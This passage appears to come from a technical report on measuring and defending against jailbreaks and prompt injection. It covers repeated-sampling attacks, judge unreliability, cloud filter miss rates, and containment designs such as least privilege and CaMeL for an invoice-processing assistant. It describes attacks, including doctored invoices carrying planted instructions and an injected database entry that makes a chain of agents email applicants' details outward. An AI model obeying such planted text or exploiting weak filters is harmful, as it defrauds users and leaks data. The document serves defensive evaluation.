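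Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, 50 times each at a high temperature (the setting for how random the model's word choices are). For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with about 50 tries, although a different judge decided what counted as a success. A tester who reports a new attack should therefore also report how often the unaltered request succeeds with the same number of tries.

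### What repetition adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the doctored invoices really work 4% of the time, a supplier who sends one every month has a 39% chance of at least one success within a year.

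The same formula shows how high the true success rate could still be after a test with no successes. Suppose the assistant resists all 60 attempts. The tester sets the chance of 60 failures in a row, (1 − p)⁶⁰, to 5% and solves for the success rate p. The answer is 4.9%, so a true rate of nearly 5% is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

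When some attempts succeed, the tester can calculate a range for the success rate with the Clopper-Pearson method, which *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) applies to attacks on computer hardware. For 8 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% range is about 1.7% to 7.7%. The supplier's chance of succeeding within a year could therefore be from about 19% to 62%.

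These calculations fail if the attempts aren't independent, and they often aren't, because some inputs work better than others. Suppose one of the ten invoices works 40% of the time and the rest never work. The average is still 4%, but a supplier who picks one of the ten at random and sends it every month has about a 10% chance of success within a year, not 39%. For the same reason, we learn less about invoices in general from 200 runs of ten invoices than from one run each of 200 different invoices, so the range above is probably too narrow.

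The average success rate can also stay flat while the risk from repeated tries grows. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, the average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, so the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose.

Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but doesn't eliminate variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them.

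### False alarms and overlapping filters

A filter's score also depends on how many of its inputs are hostile. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. On a test set that was half hostile, the same filter would have a precision of about 99%.

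The filter could still be useful. A clerk who checked all 1,089 flagged invoices would find 90 attacks, and only about 1 in 9,900 of the unflagged invoices would contain an attack. But if the company automatically blocked every flagged invoice, it would reject about 11 honest ones for every attack it stopped.

A second filter helps less the more its errors overlap with the first one's. Two filters that each miss 10% of hostile inputs will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same inputs. Vendors' separate miss rates don't show this overlap, so the tester has to run both filters on the same hostile inputs and count how many get past both.

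Some evidence suggests that such errors overlap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, which can also serve as filters. One judge judged 54% of answers correctly overall, but only 17% of those that the other three all misjudged. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they all agreed.

### How to decide whether an attack succeeded

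A tester can score a doctored-invoice test by comparing account numbers, but a test for harmful answers has no such clear rule, and different scoring methods can disagree widely.

A keyword rule counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase, such as "I can't help", as a success. It takes little compute and always gives the same answer the same score, but it doesn't check whether the answer is harmful or even relevant. The main automated alternatives are a trained classifier and a language model that judges each answer against written instructions.

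Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared all three methods. Their model-based judge used the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, an earlier evaluation method:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer rated 3 on both gets a score of exactly 0.5 and fails, because success requires more than 0.5. Raising either rating to 4 makes it a success.

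The table gives success rates per request. The first two rows combine results from three small open models, and the last row is for Llama 2 7B alone.

| Test | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Model with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests translated into less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Requests presented as fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Unaltered requests, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

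The translated requests rarely produced useful answers. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. For the requests presented as fiction, the classifier found fewer successes than the judge model did, so neither method is always stricter.

The researchers also read the answers to the unaltered requests and estimated a success rate of about 42%. They call this estimate informal, but it is much closer to the judge model's 50% than to the keyword rule's 100%.

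Changing only the judge model can also change a test's score. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share rated as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, while the share rated as anything other than refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%. Small judge models often classed harmful answers as evasion, especially when the harmful content was inside a story.

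One small model used as a judge classified none of another 900 answers as compliant, although it agreed with the main reference judge on 78% of them. Agreement was high mainly because most of the answers were obvious refusals. A tester who relied on that judge could have declared an unsafe model safe. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of answers in each category, which would make a missing category obvious.

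Human review is slower and doesn't remove all doubt. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of reviewers agreed on 85% of answers in one sample and 79% in another. After adjustment for how the samples were drawn, the reviewers found compliance in about 27% and 28% of answers, compared with 17% and 15% for the reference judge. The reviewers used more categories than the judge, so their different instructions may explain some of the gap.

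Better-designed automated judges can come close to human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six methods on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels for 92% of the answers in one set and 95% in the other. The JADES researchers also created one of the sets, but JADES came first on both.

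A judge can have high accuracy and still judge poorly if successes are rare. In one of the sets Mu used, people labelled 73 of the 330 answers as successful, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. On the same set, *JailMeter* (2026) reports a method with 80% accuracy but only 53% precision, which means that nearly half of the answers the method labelled successful were not.

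*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges performed only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. The result applies to difficult cases, so it doesn't contradict the high agreement that Mu found on a more varied set.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate, but it fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack.

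A judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose both models give harmful answers half the time. If the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

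### Whether the answer has to be useful

A model can comply with a request in detail and still give a wrong answer. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, break answers into steps and check whether each is correct. Many answers that earlier methods counted as successful jailbreaks failed this check. In an example from *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), the request concerned physical assault, but the answer was about assault on the internet. Earlier methods still counted the answer as a success because it contained harmful content.

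The human reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. That makes sense for a test of refusals, because a model that gives faulty instructions now may give working ones after an upgrade. To estimate how much a model would help a criminal, a tester also has to check whether the instructions work. A report can give both the rate of attempted compliance and the rate of working answers, but it should label each one.

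### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and silent updates

A fixed test uses the same inputs every time, so a company can run it before and after a repair. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees each result and uses it to change the next attempt. The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to adaptive tests, because the chance of success may change with each attempt.

A fixed test can make protection look better than it is, since developers may tune a filter to block the known examples without stopping close variants. An adaptive test is more realistic, but its result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts in advance and reporting success both per attempt and cumulatively. The report should also state whether testing continues after an early success, because stopping leaves fewer attempts to count.

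How an attacker divides the attempts can matter as much as how many there are. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, while one based on fiction succeeded on 32%. They then cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and let the fiction attack try five times instead of once. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16%, and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

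Some adaptive attacks use an automated judge to decide what to try next, and may exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the model's weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as several attacks progressed. The tester should therefore use a different judge for the final score and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

A tester can detect some unannounced changes to the provider's model or filter by rerunning a small fixed set of inputs at regular intervals. A commercial judge model can change too, so the tester should save every answer and record the judge's exact version. If the judge changes between June and September, the tester can rescore the June answers with the new judge to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the assistant.

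Small differences between test dates may be due to chance. If doctored invoices succeeded in 8 of 200 runs in June and 2 of 200 in September, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The company shouldn't conclude from that evidence alone that a repair worked.

### Checking a filter without reading its inputs

A company may want to know how well its filter performs on real traffic, but privacy rules can prevent employees from reading customers' messages. Many commercial filters also return only a decision, without a confidence score. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose using a separate model to estimate whether each decision was right. The researchers work at Microsoft. Their model estimates:

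P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

Here x is the input, ŷ is the filter's decision and y is the correct decision. The model learns from labelled examples collected elsewhere, then receives a live input and the filter's decision on it. No person has to read the input, and the model needs no access to the filter's internal workings.

Faulkner and colleagues tested this on three open filters, pretending they could see only the filters' decisions. They used 13 sets of labelled text, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each time, they kept one set aside for testing and took their examples from the other 12, to imitate a filter receiving unfamiliar traffic.

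The filters made the right decision 58%, 68% and 69% of the time, averaged across the sets. The best estimators, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten examples, correctly judged 84%, 79% and 83% of those decisions. This is clearly better than assuming that the filter is always right. But anyone who knows whether a yes-or-no decision is correct also knows the correct decision, so the estimator is in effect a second filter. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 classifying these inputs better than the smaller filters do.

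The method is more useful for choosing which decisions to check. Some smaller estimators gave each decision a probability of being correct, so the researchers could rank the decisions. With the best rankings, a company could accept 37.5% to 52% of decisions, depending on the filter, with an error rate of 15%, and send the rest to a stronger filter. Without ranking, the error rate was 33% to 44%.

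Even in the best case, the probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so a company can't average them to find out how often its filter is right. Faulkner and colleagues also tried a stricter form of privacy, in which the estimator received only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of the text. This changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 points compared with trusting every decision.

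CorrectGuard also assumes that the labelled examples are similar enough to the company's real traffic. The tests covered only text, so they don't show whether the method would work on photographs of invoices. Ordinary traffic is also mostly harmless, and the method brought no improvement on the one entirely harmless set when tested with the weakest filter. The three filters wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless inputs on average. If those rates held on traffic where only 1 input in 1,000 was hostile, the filter would be right at least 90% of the time, so using an estimator with 84% accuracy would be worse than simply trusting the filter.

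## How well filters have performed in tests

Published miss rates for the same filter can differ widely. Azure's text filter missed 6% of the harmful prompts in one test and every harmful finance text in another. Both results may be accurate, because the two tests defined harm differently. A company comparing filters also needs to know their settings and how many harmless inputs they blocked, because a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

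### Harmful text

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on more than 100,000 texts from eight fields, including finance, law and social media. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, such as platform guidelines and government regulations, and used language models with little safety training to write texts that broke the rules. They also generated harmless counterparts on the same topics. Two of the researchers also work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the study, but none of the 19 filters is the company's.

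The table shows the share of harmful texts that three cloud services missed. It includes Granite Guardian 3B, an open model from IBM, for comparison.

| Filter | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 87.3% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 72.1% | 47.0% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's current moderation endpoint | 85.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 53.1% |
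| Granite Guardian 3B | 18.4% | 14.0% | 25.7% | 15.6% | 10.0% |

Azure failed almost completely outside social media, mostly because its four categories don't cover topics such as advice on insider trading or forged evidence. The missing categories explain less of its poor result on social media, although the rules there also cover offences that most filters handle badly. On Instagram's rules, the 19 filters had an average F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

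*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Azure service on material much better suited to it. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about Azure's four categories and rated them on Azure's severity scale. The researchers work at Microsoft and at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, so this is partly Microsoft's test of its own product.

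With the threshold at Medium, the filter blocked 581 of the 618 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 6%, and wrongly blocked 41 of the 632 harmless ones, or 6.5%. The two studies suggest that Azure's filter is good at recognising the harms it was designed for, at least in short English prompts, but poor at recognising most others.

The filter did much worse on the models' replies. It missed 30 of the 46 harmful ones, or 65%, and 104 of the 120 replies it flagged were harmless. With so few harmful replies, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 77%. Length may be part of the reason. The replies averaged 205 words and the prompts 19, and Hu and colleagues describe the filter as oriented towards short, prompt-like text. A company that has tested a filter only on prompts shouldn't assume it works equally well on replies.

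### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Palit and Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked for tools that protect language models from attack. They found 13 in August 2024 but tested only seven, because many vendors didn't take part. Their main test used 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts, written for a translator, a personal finance assistant, a database tool and a general chatbot. Some of the harmless prompts imitated the style of an attack.

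They tested each prompt alone, then again with the application's standing instructions in front of it. They also tested the tools on Deepset, a public collection of 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that three of the tools missed, followed by the share of harmless prompts they flagged.

| Tool | Prompt alone | With standing instructions | Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|
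| Azure's Prompt Shields | 64% / 6.6% | 52% / 7.4% | 61% / 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 50% / 5.7% | 29% / 14.0% | 29% / 0.7% |
| ProtectAI's LLM Guard | 40% / 12.3% | 44% / 36.3% | 59% / 1.0% |

Palit and Woods also asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to classify the prompts. It had the highest accuracy on prompts alone, 84.8%, but flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Accuracy is a poor guide here because flagging every prompt would have scored 76%. Their breakdown by type of attack is less reliable than the totals. For example, in the breakdown GPT-3.5 missed every manually written attack when the standing instructions were included, but in the totals it caught 98.9% of all attacks.

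Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells products for protecting AI systems and so benefits if customers think the built-in filters are inadequate. The group ran every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same language model on all three platforms. It finished testing before March 10, 2025.

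The attacks were 123 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and human reviewers had judged that all of them had worked before. Platform 1's input filter missed 47% of them, Platform 2's missed 9% and Platform 3's missed 7%. The same filters wrongly blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, respectively. Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts.

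The output filters caught two harmful replies on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. These counts don't give a miss rate, because the model refused many of the requests and left the filters nothing to catch. But Unit 42 found that the filters sometimes missed harmful replies when the model complied.

All these attacks came from fixed lists. An attacker who adapts the wording to the filter would probably get past it more often, as the evasion rates Hackett and colleagues measured suggest.

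### Images

There is very little independent evidence on how well cloud filters detect harmful images, and even less on how well they detect harmful text inside images. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) study how well detectors recognise deepfakes, which are faked or manipulated pictures of people. As a side check, they ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Azure AI Content Safety at their default settings to see whether either would flag the material in their experiments.

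They sent four typed prompts to both services, and neither flagged any of them. They also sent Azure 600 images, made up of 100 deepfake faces and five edited versions of each. Azure gave four images a low score for violence and the other 596 a score of zero. They didn't send images to OpenAI's endpoint, which they say needs a written description of the picture first, although it has accepted images directly since 2024.

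These results show that a company shouldn't rely on Azure's filter to catch faked faces. They don't give a miss rate for harmful images, because neither service has a category for deepfakes and a portrait normally contains no hate or violence for Azure to detect. They also provide some evidence about false alarms, since the default Medium threshold would have blocked none of the 600 images. But all the images came from the same 100 faces, so the false-positive rate on similar portraits could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

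In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three cloud image filters, including OpenAI's, which they tested on memes containing text. They measured how often simple changes to an image reversed a filter's decision, so their results don't give a miss rate for unaltered images.

*GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) and *Aetheria* (2025) both use OpenAI's and Azure's cloud services as baselines for new guardrails. In *Aetheria*, GPT-4.1 describes each picture in words, and the text-based models in the comparison judge the description, so their scores depend partly on its quality. Developers also have an interest in showing that their new guardrail beats existing ones.

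*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark, with 183,977 items from 37 sources. It covers text, images, audio and video, and includes pictures with a request written in them. The researchers tested 15 systems, including both general models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and dedicated guardrails. They found that large general models could moderate content well without special training, but that existing guardrails still had trouble with harmful intent split between media or hidden in a sophisticated jailbreak. The researchers had trained three of the guardrails on other items from the benchmark, which may have given those three an advantage.

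| Test | Systems | Images | What it can show about cloud image filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Azure AI Content Safety | 600 deepfake faces and edited versions | False alarms on portraits |
| *Aetheria* | OpenAI's and Azure's services, among others | Pictures that GPT-4.1 describes in words for text-based models | Little, where the filter judges only the description |
| Wang and colleagues | 15 multimodal models and guardrails | Public collections, some with words in the picture | Nothing directly, because no cloud moderation service took part |

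AWS has advertised that Bedrock's guardrails block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content. That is a best case, so the miss rate would be at least 12%. A company also can't use the figure to predict how the filter would perform on its own images without knowing which images AWS used, which categories it switched on and how many harmless images the same settings blocked. Harmful photographs and harmful writing require separate tests, and Bedrock reads only the first 100 words in an image, so a good result on photographs wouldn't show that it catches a harmful sentence near the bottom of an invoice.

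### Filtering before the model, after it, or both

Hu and colleagues also used their 1,250 prompts to study where a filter should go. They sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with no external filter, then worked out what the user would have received if Azure's filter had checked the prompt, the reply or both. They called an outcome useful if the user received a harmless and relevant reply. The last column of the table shows how many of the 632 harmless prompts ended in a block.

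| Position of the filter | Useful outcomes | Harmful replies shown | Prompts or replies blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Before the model | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% | 41 (6.5%) |
| After the model | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 26 (4.1%) |
| Both | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% | 65 (10.3%) |
| After, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0 |

Nearly half the prompts were harmful, but without a filter the models gave only 46 harmful replies, because they refused or safely answered most of the harmful prompts. An input filter blocks many prompts that the model would have handled safely, while an output filter only has to judge what the model wrote. In this test, filtering the input still prevented more harmful replies, because the filter was much better at judging prompts than replies.

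The large difference in useful outcomes depends on how Hu and colleagues scored refusals. They counted a refusal as useful if the model declined a harmful request and addressed what the user had asked, but they never counted a block by the filter as useful. The input filter reduced useful outcomes by 577, and at least 536 of those were replies to harmful prompts. The last column is more relevant to a company that doesn't mind whether an abusive user gets a polite refusal or an error message, and there the two positions differ by only 15 prompts.

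The two checks made mostly different mistakes. Only two harmless prompts would have been blocked by both, so using the checks together produced almost as many false alarms as the sum of their separate counts. The second check also stopped some harmful replies that the first would have let through. Of the 46 harmful replies, 12 got past both, compared with about 10 expected if the checks' errors had been independent.

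The company can choose which filters to use by deciding how many harmful replies it is willing to show. On these prompts, a limit of 3% would allow it to filter only the replies, which gives the most useful outcomes without rewriting. A limit of 2% would require the input filter, and 1% would require both. The test set is full of harmful prompts, so the company would have to repeat the measurement on inputs more like its own.

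A second test used 5,654 public prompts from ToxicChat, replies from GPT-5 and a different filter. Checking only replies again produced the most useful outcomes, at 92.6%, compared with 84.3% for checking only prompts and 83.2% for checking both. It also let harmful replies through most often, at 0.62%, compared with 0.28% for prompts and 0.19% for both. Language models judged the replies in this test, and nobody checked those judgments against human labels.

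The differences were much smaller on ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production traffic. Filtering only the replies, instead of both prompts and replies, reduced the number of harmless prompts that ended in a block from about 178 to 140 and raised the number of harmful replies shown from about 118 to 120. An automatic judge labeled the messages because privacy rules prevented people from reading them, so a difference of two replies could easily be a labeling error.

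All these results come from tests of chat. Checking only the reply is riskier for the invoice assistant, because it can act before the filter has run.

### Rewriting instead of blocking

For the last row of the table, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote each flagged reply, and the filter checked the new version. Of the 120 flagged replies, 117 passed after rewriting, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Most of the original replies had been harmless, so rewriting largely recovered answers that the filter should have allowed. Rewriting couldn't help with the 30 harmful replies that the filter had not flagged.

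Choosing how to handle a flagged reply and rewriting it took 0.47 seconds on average, not counting the filter's own checks. The process also made some replies worse. Some on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis services that the original had included. In another case, the model had explained why a stereotype about a religious group was false, and the system replaced the explanation with a short refusal. Reviewers rated both versions safe and relevant, so the main score didn't reflect the loss.

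### Which harmless inputs get blocked

Code and mathematics caused most of the false alarms in Unit 42's test. Platforms 1 and 2 together blocked seven harmless prompts at the input, all of them requests to review code. Platform 3 blocked 95 mathematical questions, 25 code review requests, six factual questions and five requests to create or describe an image. Unit 42 suggests that the filters may mistake code for an attack, but it doesn't offer a similar explanation for the mathematics.

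Clerks in the accounts department often ask for calculations. If their requests contain more arithmetic than Unit 42's set did, a filter like Platform 3's could block an even larger share of them.

A developer's own instructions to the model can also cause false alarms. LLM Guard flagged 12.3% of the harmless prompts that Palit and Woods submitted alone, but 36.3% when the application's standing instructions came first. A detector that looks for commands may fail to identify these instructions as the developer's. The problem can be avoided, since Azure's rate barely changed, from 6.6% to 7.4%. Before connecting a detector, a developer should find out which parts of the conversation it is designed to check.

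Harmless text about a harmful subject is another source of errors. Kang and colleagues deliberately included such text in their test. On social media, their filters' average precision was 70%, so about three alarms in ten were wrong. But the filters caught only 48% of the harmful texts on average, so in this test they were more prone to miss harm than to raise false alarms. If a bank's filter blocks a customer's question about how to recognise fraud, that is a false alarm, and a test made up only of fraudulent requests wouldn't reveal it.

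For multimodal systems, Wang and colleagues designed two tests in which every alarm is an error. In one, they paired harmless pictures, recordings and videos with typed questions whose wording is common in jailbreak collections. In the other, they replaced the content with a blank picture, a silent recording or repeated filler words. They report many false alarms in both. A guardrail that flags a blank picture must be reacting to something other than harmful content, so it may also classify some real pictures correctly for the wrong reason.

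A tester could easily adapt both checks for the invoice assistant. The tester would submit a blank page with the clerk's usual question and, separately, an ordinary invoice with a request to carry out the steps shown on the page. If the filter blocks either one, the company will know that its false alarms don't depend only on what suppliers send.

### Why rankings change between studies

Which of two filters catches more can depend on the policy used in the test. In the test by Kang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught 55% of harmful social media messages and Bedrock caught 28%. On rules from the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 4 caught 4% and Bedrock caught 27%. An average across all eight fields would hide this difference and be of little use to a company that works in only one.

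Thresholds also differ between studies. *Aetheria* counted a text as harmful if Azure scored it 2 or higher, while Hu and colleagues blocked only at 4 or higher. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the input filter blocked 25% of prompts with its threshold at High, 50% at Medium and 66% at Low. Unit 42 used the strictest setting on every platform, which shows how much the filters can catch, but few businesses would accept as many false alarms as Platform 3 produced. A fairer comparison would set every filter to block the same share of harmless inputs, then compare their miss rates.

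The mix of harmful and harmless items also affects some scores. Palit and Woods suggest that vendors may have trained their tools on Deepset, a public collection, because accuracy was higher on it. Azure's accuracy rose from 50% in the main test to 77% on Deepset, mostly because Deepset has a larger share of harmless prompts, all of which Azure classified correctly. The share of attacks it caught rose only from 36% to 39%. Lakera's improvement is more consistent with their explanation, since it caught 71% of the attacks in Deepset and 50% in the new collection when the prompts stood alone. The researchers acknowledge that Deepset may also contain easier attacks.

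These rankings may not hold for other languages. Hu and colleagues tested only English, and Kang and colleagues took most of their rules from Western institutions and global platforms, so the best filter in either study may not be the best for Polish invoices.

Newer versions can change how filters rank, and they can do worse in some categories. In tests against Instagram's rules, the average F1 score of Meta's Llama Guard models rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. A company concerned mainly about hate speech could therefore have lost some protection by upgrading from the third version to the fourth.

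## Limiting the damage when a filter misses

A filter that misses one hostile invoice in 20 may be good enough if a misled assistant can do little harm, but even one miss in 1,000 may be too many if the assistant can empty a bank account. OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to limit what a misled model can do. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the previous edition, gives a reason: it is unclear whether there is any foolproof way to prevent injection.

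### Containment or better filters

The alternative is to keep improving models and classifiers until attacks rarely succeed. The best argument for this is that the assistant stays useful, because it can learn to ignore planted instructions without losing work-saving abilities such as making payments. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), further training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, cut the success rate of planted instructions from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 25% to 32%. These were the easiest tasks in the benchmark, but Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 with added safeguards, where no attack succeeded in 129 browser environments, also suggest that this approach can work.

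The best argument for containment is that attackers adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and injections. Even if each attack had only a 0.9% chance of success, independent of the others, a malicious supplier who tried once a month would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. A rule in the accounting system that blocks payments to unknown accounts works however the attacker words the instruction.

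The case for containment is much stronger for payments than for forbidden text, where the output is itself the harm. If a user gets a model to write a threatening letter, the company can suspend the account afterwards, but the user already has the letter. Preventing this kind of harm depends mostly on filters and refusals.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions it needs, which limits what an assistant can do after an injection succeeds. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends addressing excessive agency by minimising an assistant's tools, what each tool can do, and each tool's permissions. For the invoice assistant, the company could remove the payment tool, let the supplier tool read records but not change them, and restrict the supplier tool to one department's accounts.

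AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* warns about the "confused deputy", a program that someone uses to do what they don't have permission to do themselves. AWS is concerned with one cloud service acting for another, but the invoice assistant can have the same problem. The assistant has a login to the accounting system, so a supplier without one could use an invoice to act through it.

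The drawback of restricting an assistant's permissions is mostly the administrative work. Someone has to decide which permissions the assistant needs and revise them when its job changes, and a legitimate task will fail if a permission it needs is forgotten. Rules that look alike can also apply to different things. In AWS's guide, a policy on a private network connection covers only requests that use that connection, while a policy for the whole organisation covers only identities in the company's own accounts.

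The test plan includes direct requests made with the assistant's credentials. A tester can extend these requests to cover every forbidden action, then repeat them from another network and with an identity from outside the company's accounts, since either change could bypass one of the policies.

### Separating untrusted content from instructions

A developer can mark untrusted text or isolate it. Azure's Spotlighting marks it, but the model still reads the document and may follow instructions in it. Developers can also train a model to give their instructions priority over text in documents. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this training reduces the risk of injection but doesn't eliminate it.

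Isolation keeps the untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a design called CaMeL that uses two models. In the invoice assistant, it would work as follows:

1. The clerk uploads an invoice and asks for a draft payment.
2. A privileged model reads her request but never the invoice. It writes a short program that extracts the supplier, amount and account number, then drafts a payment with them.
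3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns those three values.
4. Ordinary software runs the program. It tracks which values came from the invoice and checks them against the company's rules before each tool call.

A program that has no step for sending email cannot follow an instruction in an invoice to email the supplier list to a stranger.

The invoice can still supply a false account number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that untrusted data can distort an agent's decisions without being worded as a command. A fraudster who copies a genuine invoice and changes only the account number gives the program the kind of value it expects. The rules in step 4 have to stop this, for example by rejecting any account number that differs from the one in the supplier's record.

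Exceptions to those rules need care. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar system, FIDES, which can let values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, pass a check on the assumption that an attacker can't do much with them. But in an accounts department, a single "yes" could matter a lot if the question was whether a supplier had changed banks. The FIDES evaluation did not use this exception.

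Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark extended to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. The original benchmark, released in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 tasks and 629 security tests. In the extended version, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. They then built a version of CaMeL that also protects the messages between agents, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. None of these tests included company rules like those in step 4, so the results show little about false account numbers.

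The 0.2% also understates what a targeted attacker could do. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, a second summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated everything from the second as its user's instructions, so it obeyed the planted text and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent was secure by itself. The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if one agent read invoices and passed written summaries to another that drafted payments.

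Isolation makes some tasks harder. Protecting the messages between agents reduced usefulness, though only modestly for the strongest models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that isolation also limits how well an agent can combine information from different sources. For example, a clerk might ask the assistant to do whatever a supplier's covering letter requests. The privileged model can't plan that without reading the letter, which would break the isolation.

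*AgentVisor* (2026) leaves the main agent unchanged and has a separate checker inspect each tool call. When the checker finds a violation, it gives the agent feedback and one chance to correct itself. This reduced attack success to 0.65%, with an average loss of usefulness of 1.45%. However, an attacker who knows how the checker works may be able to deceive it, because it judges the meaning of an action.

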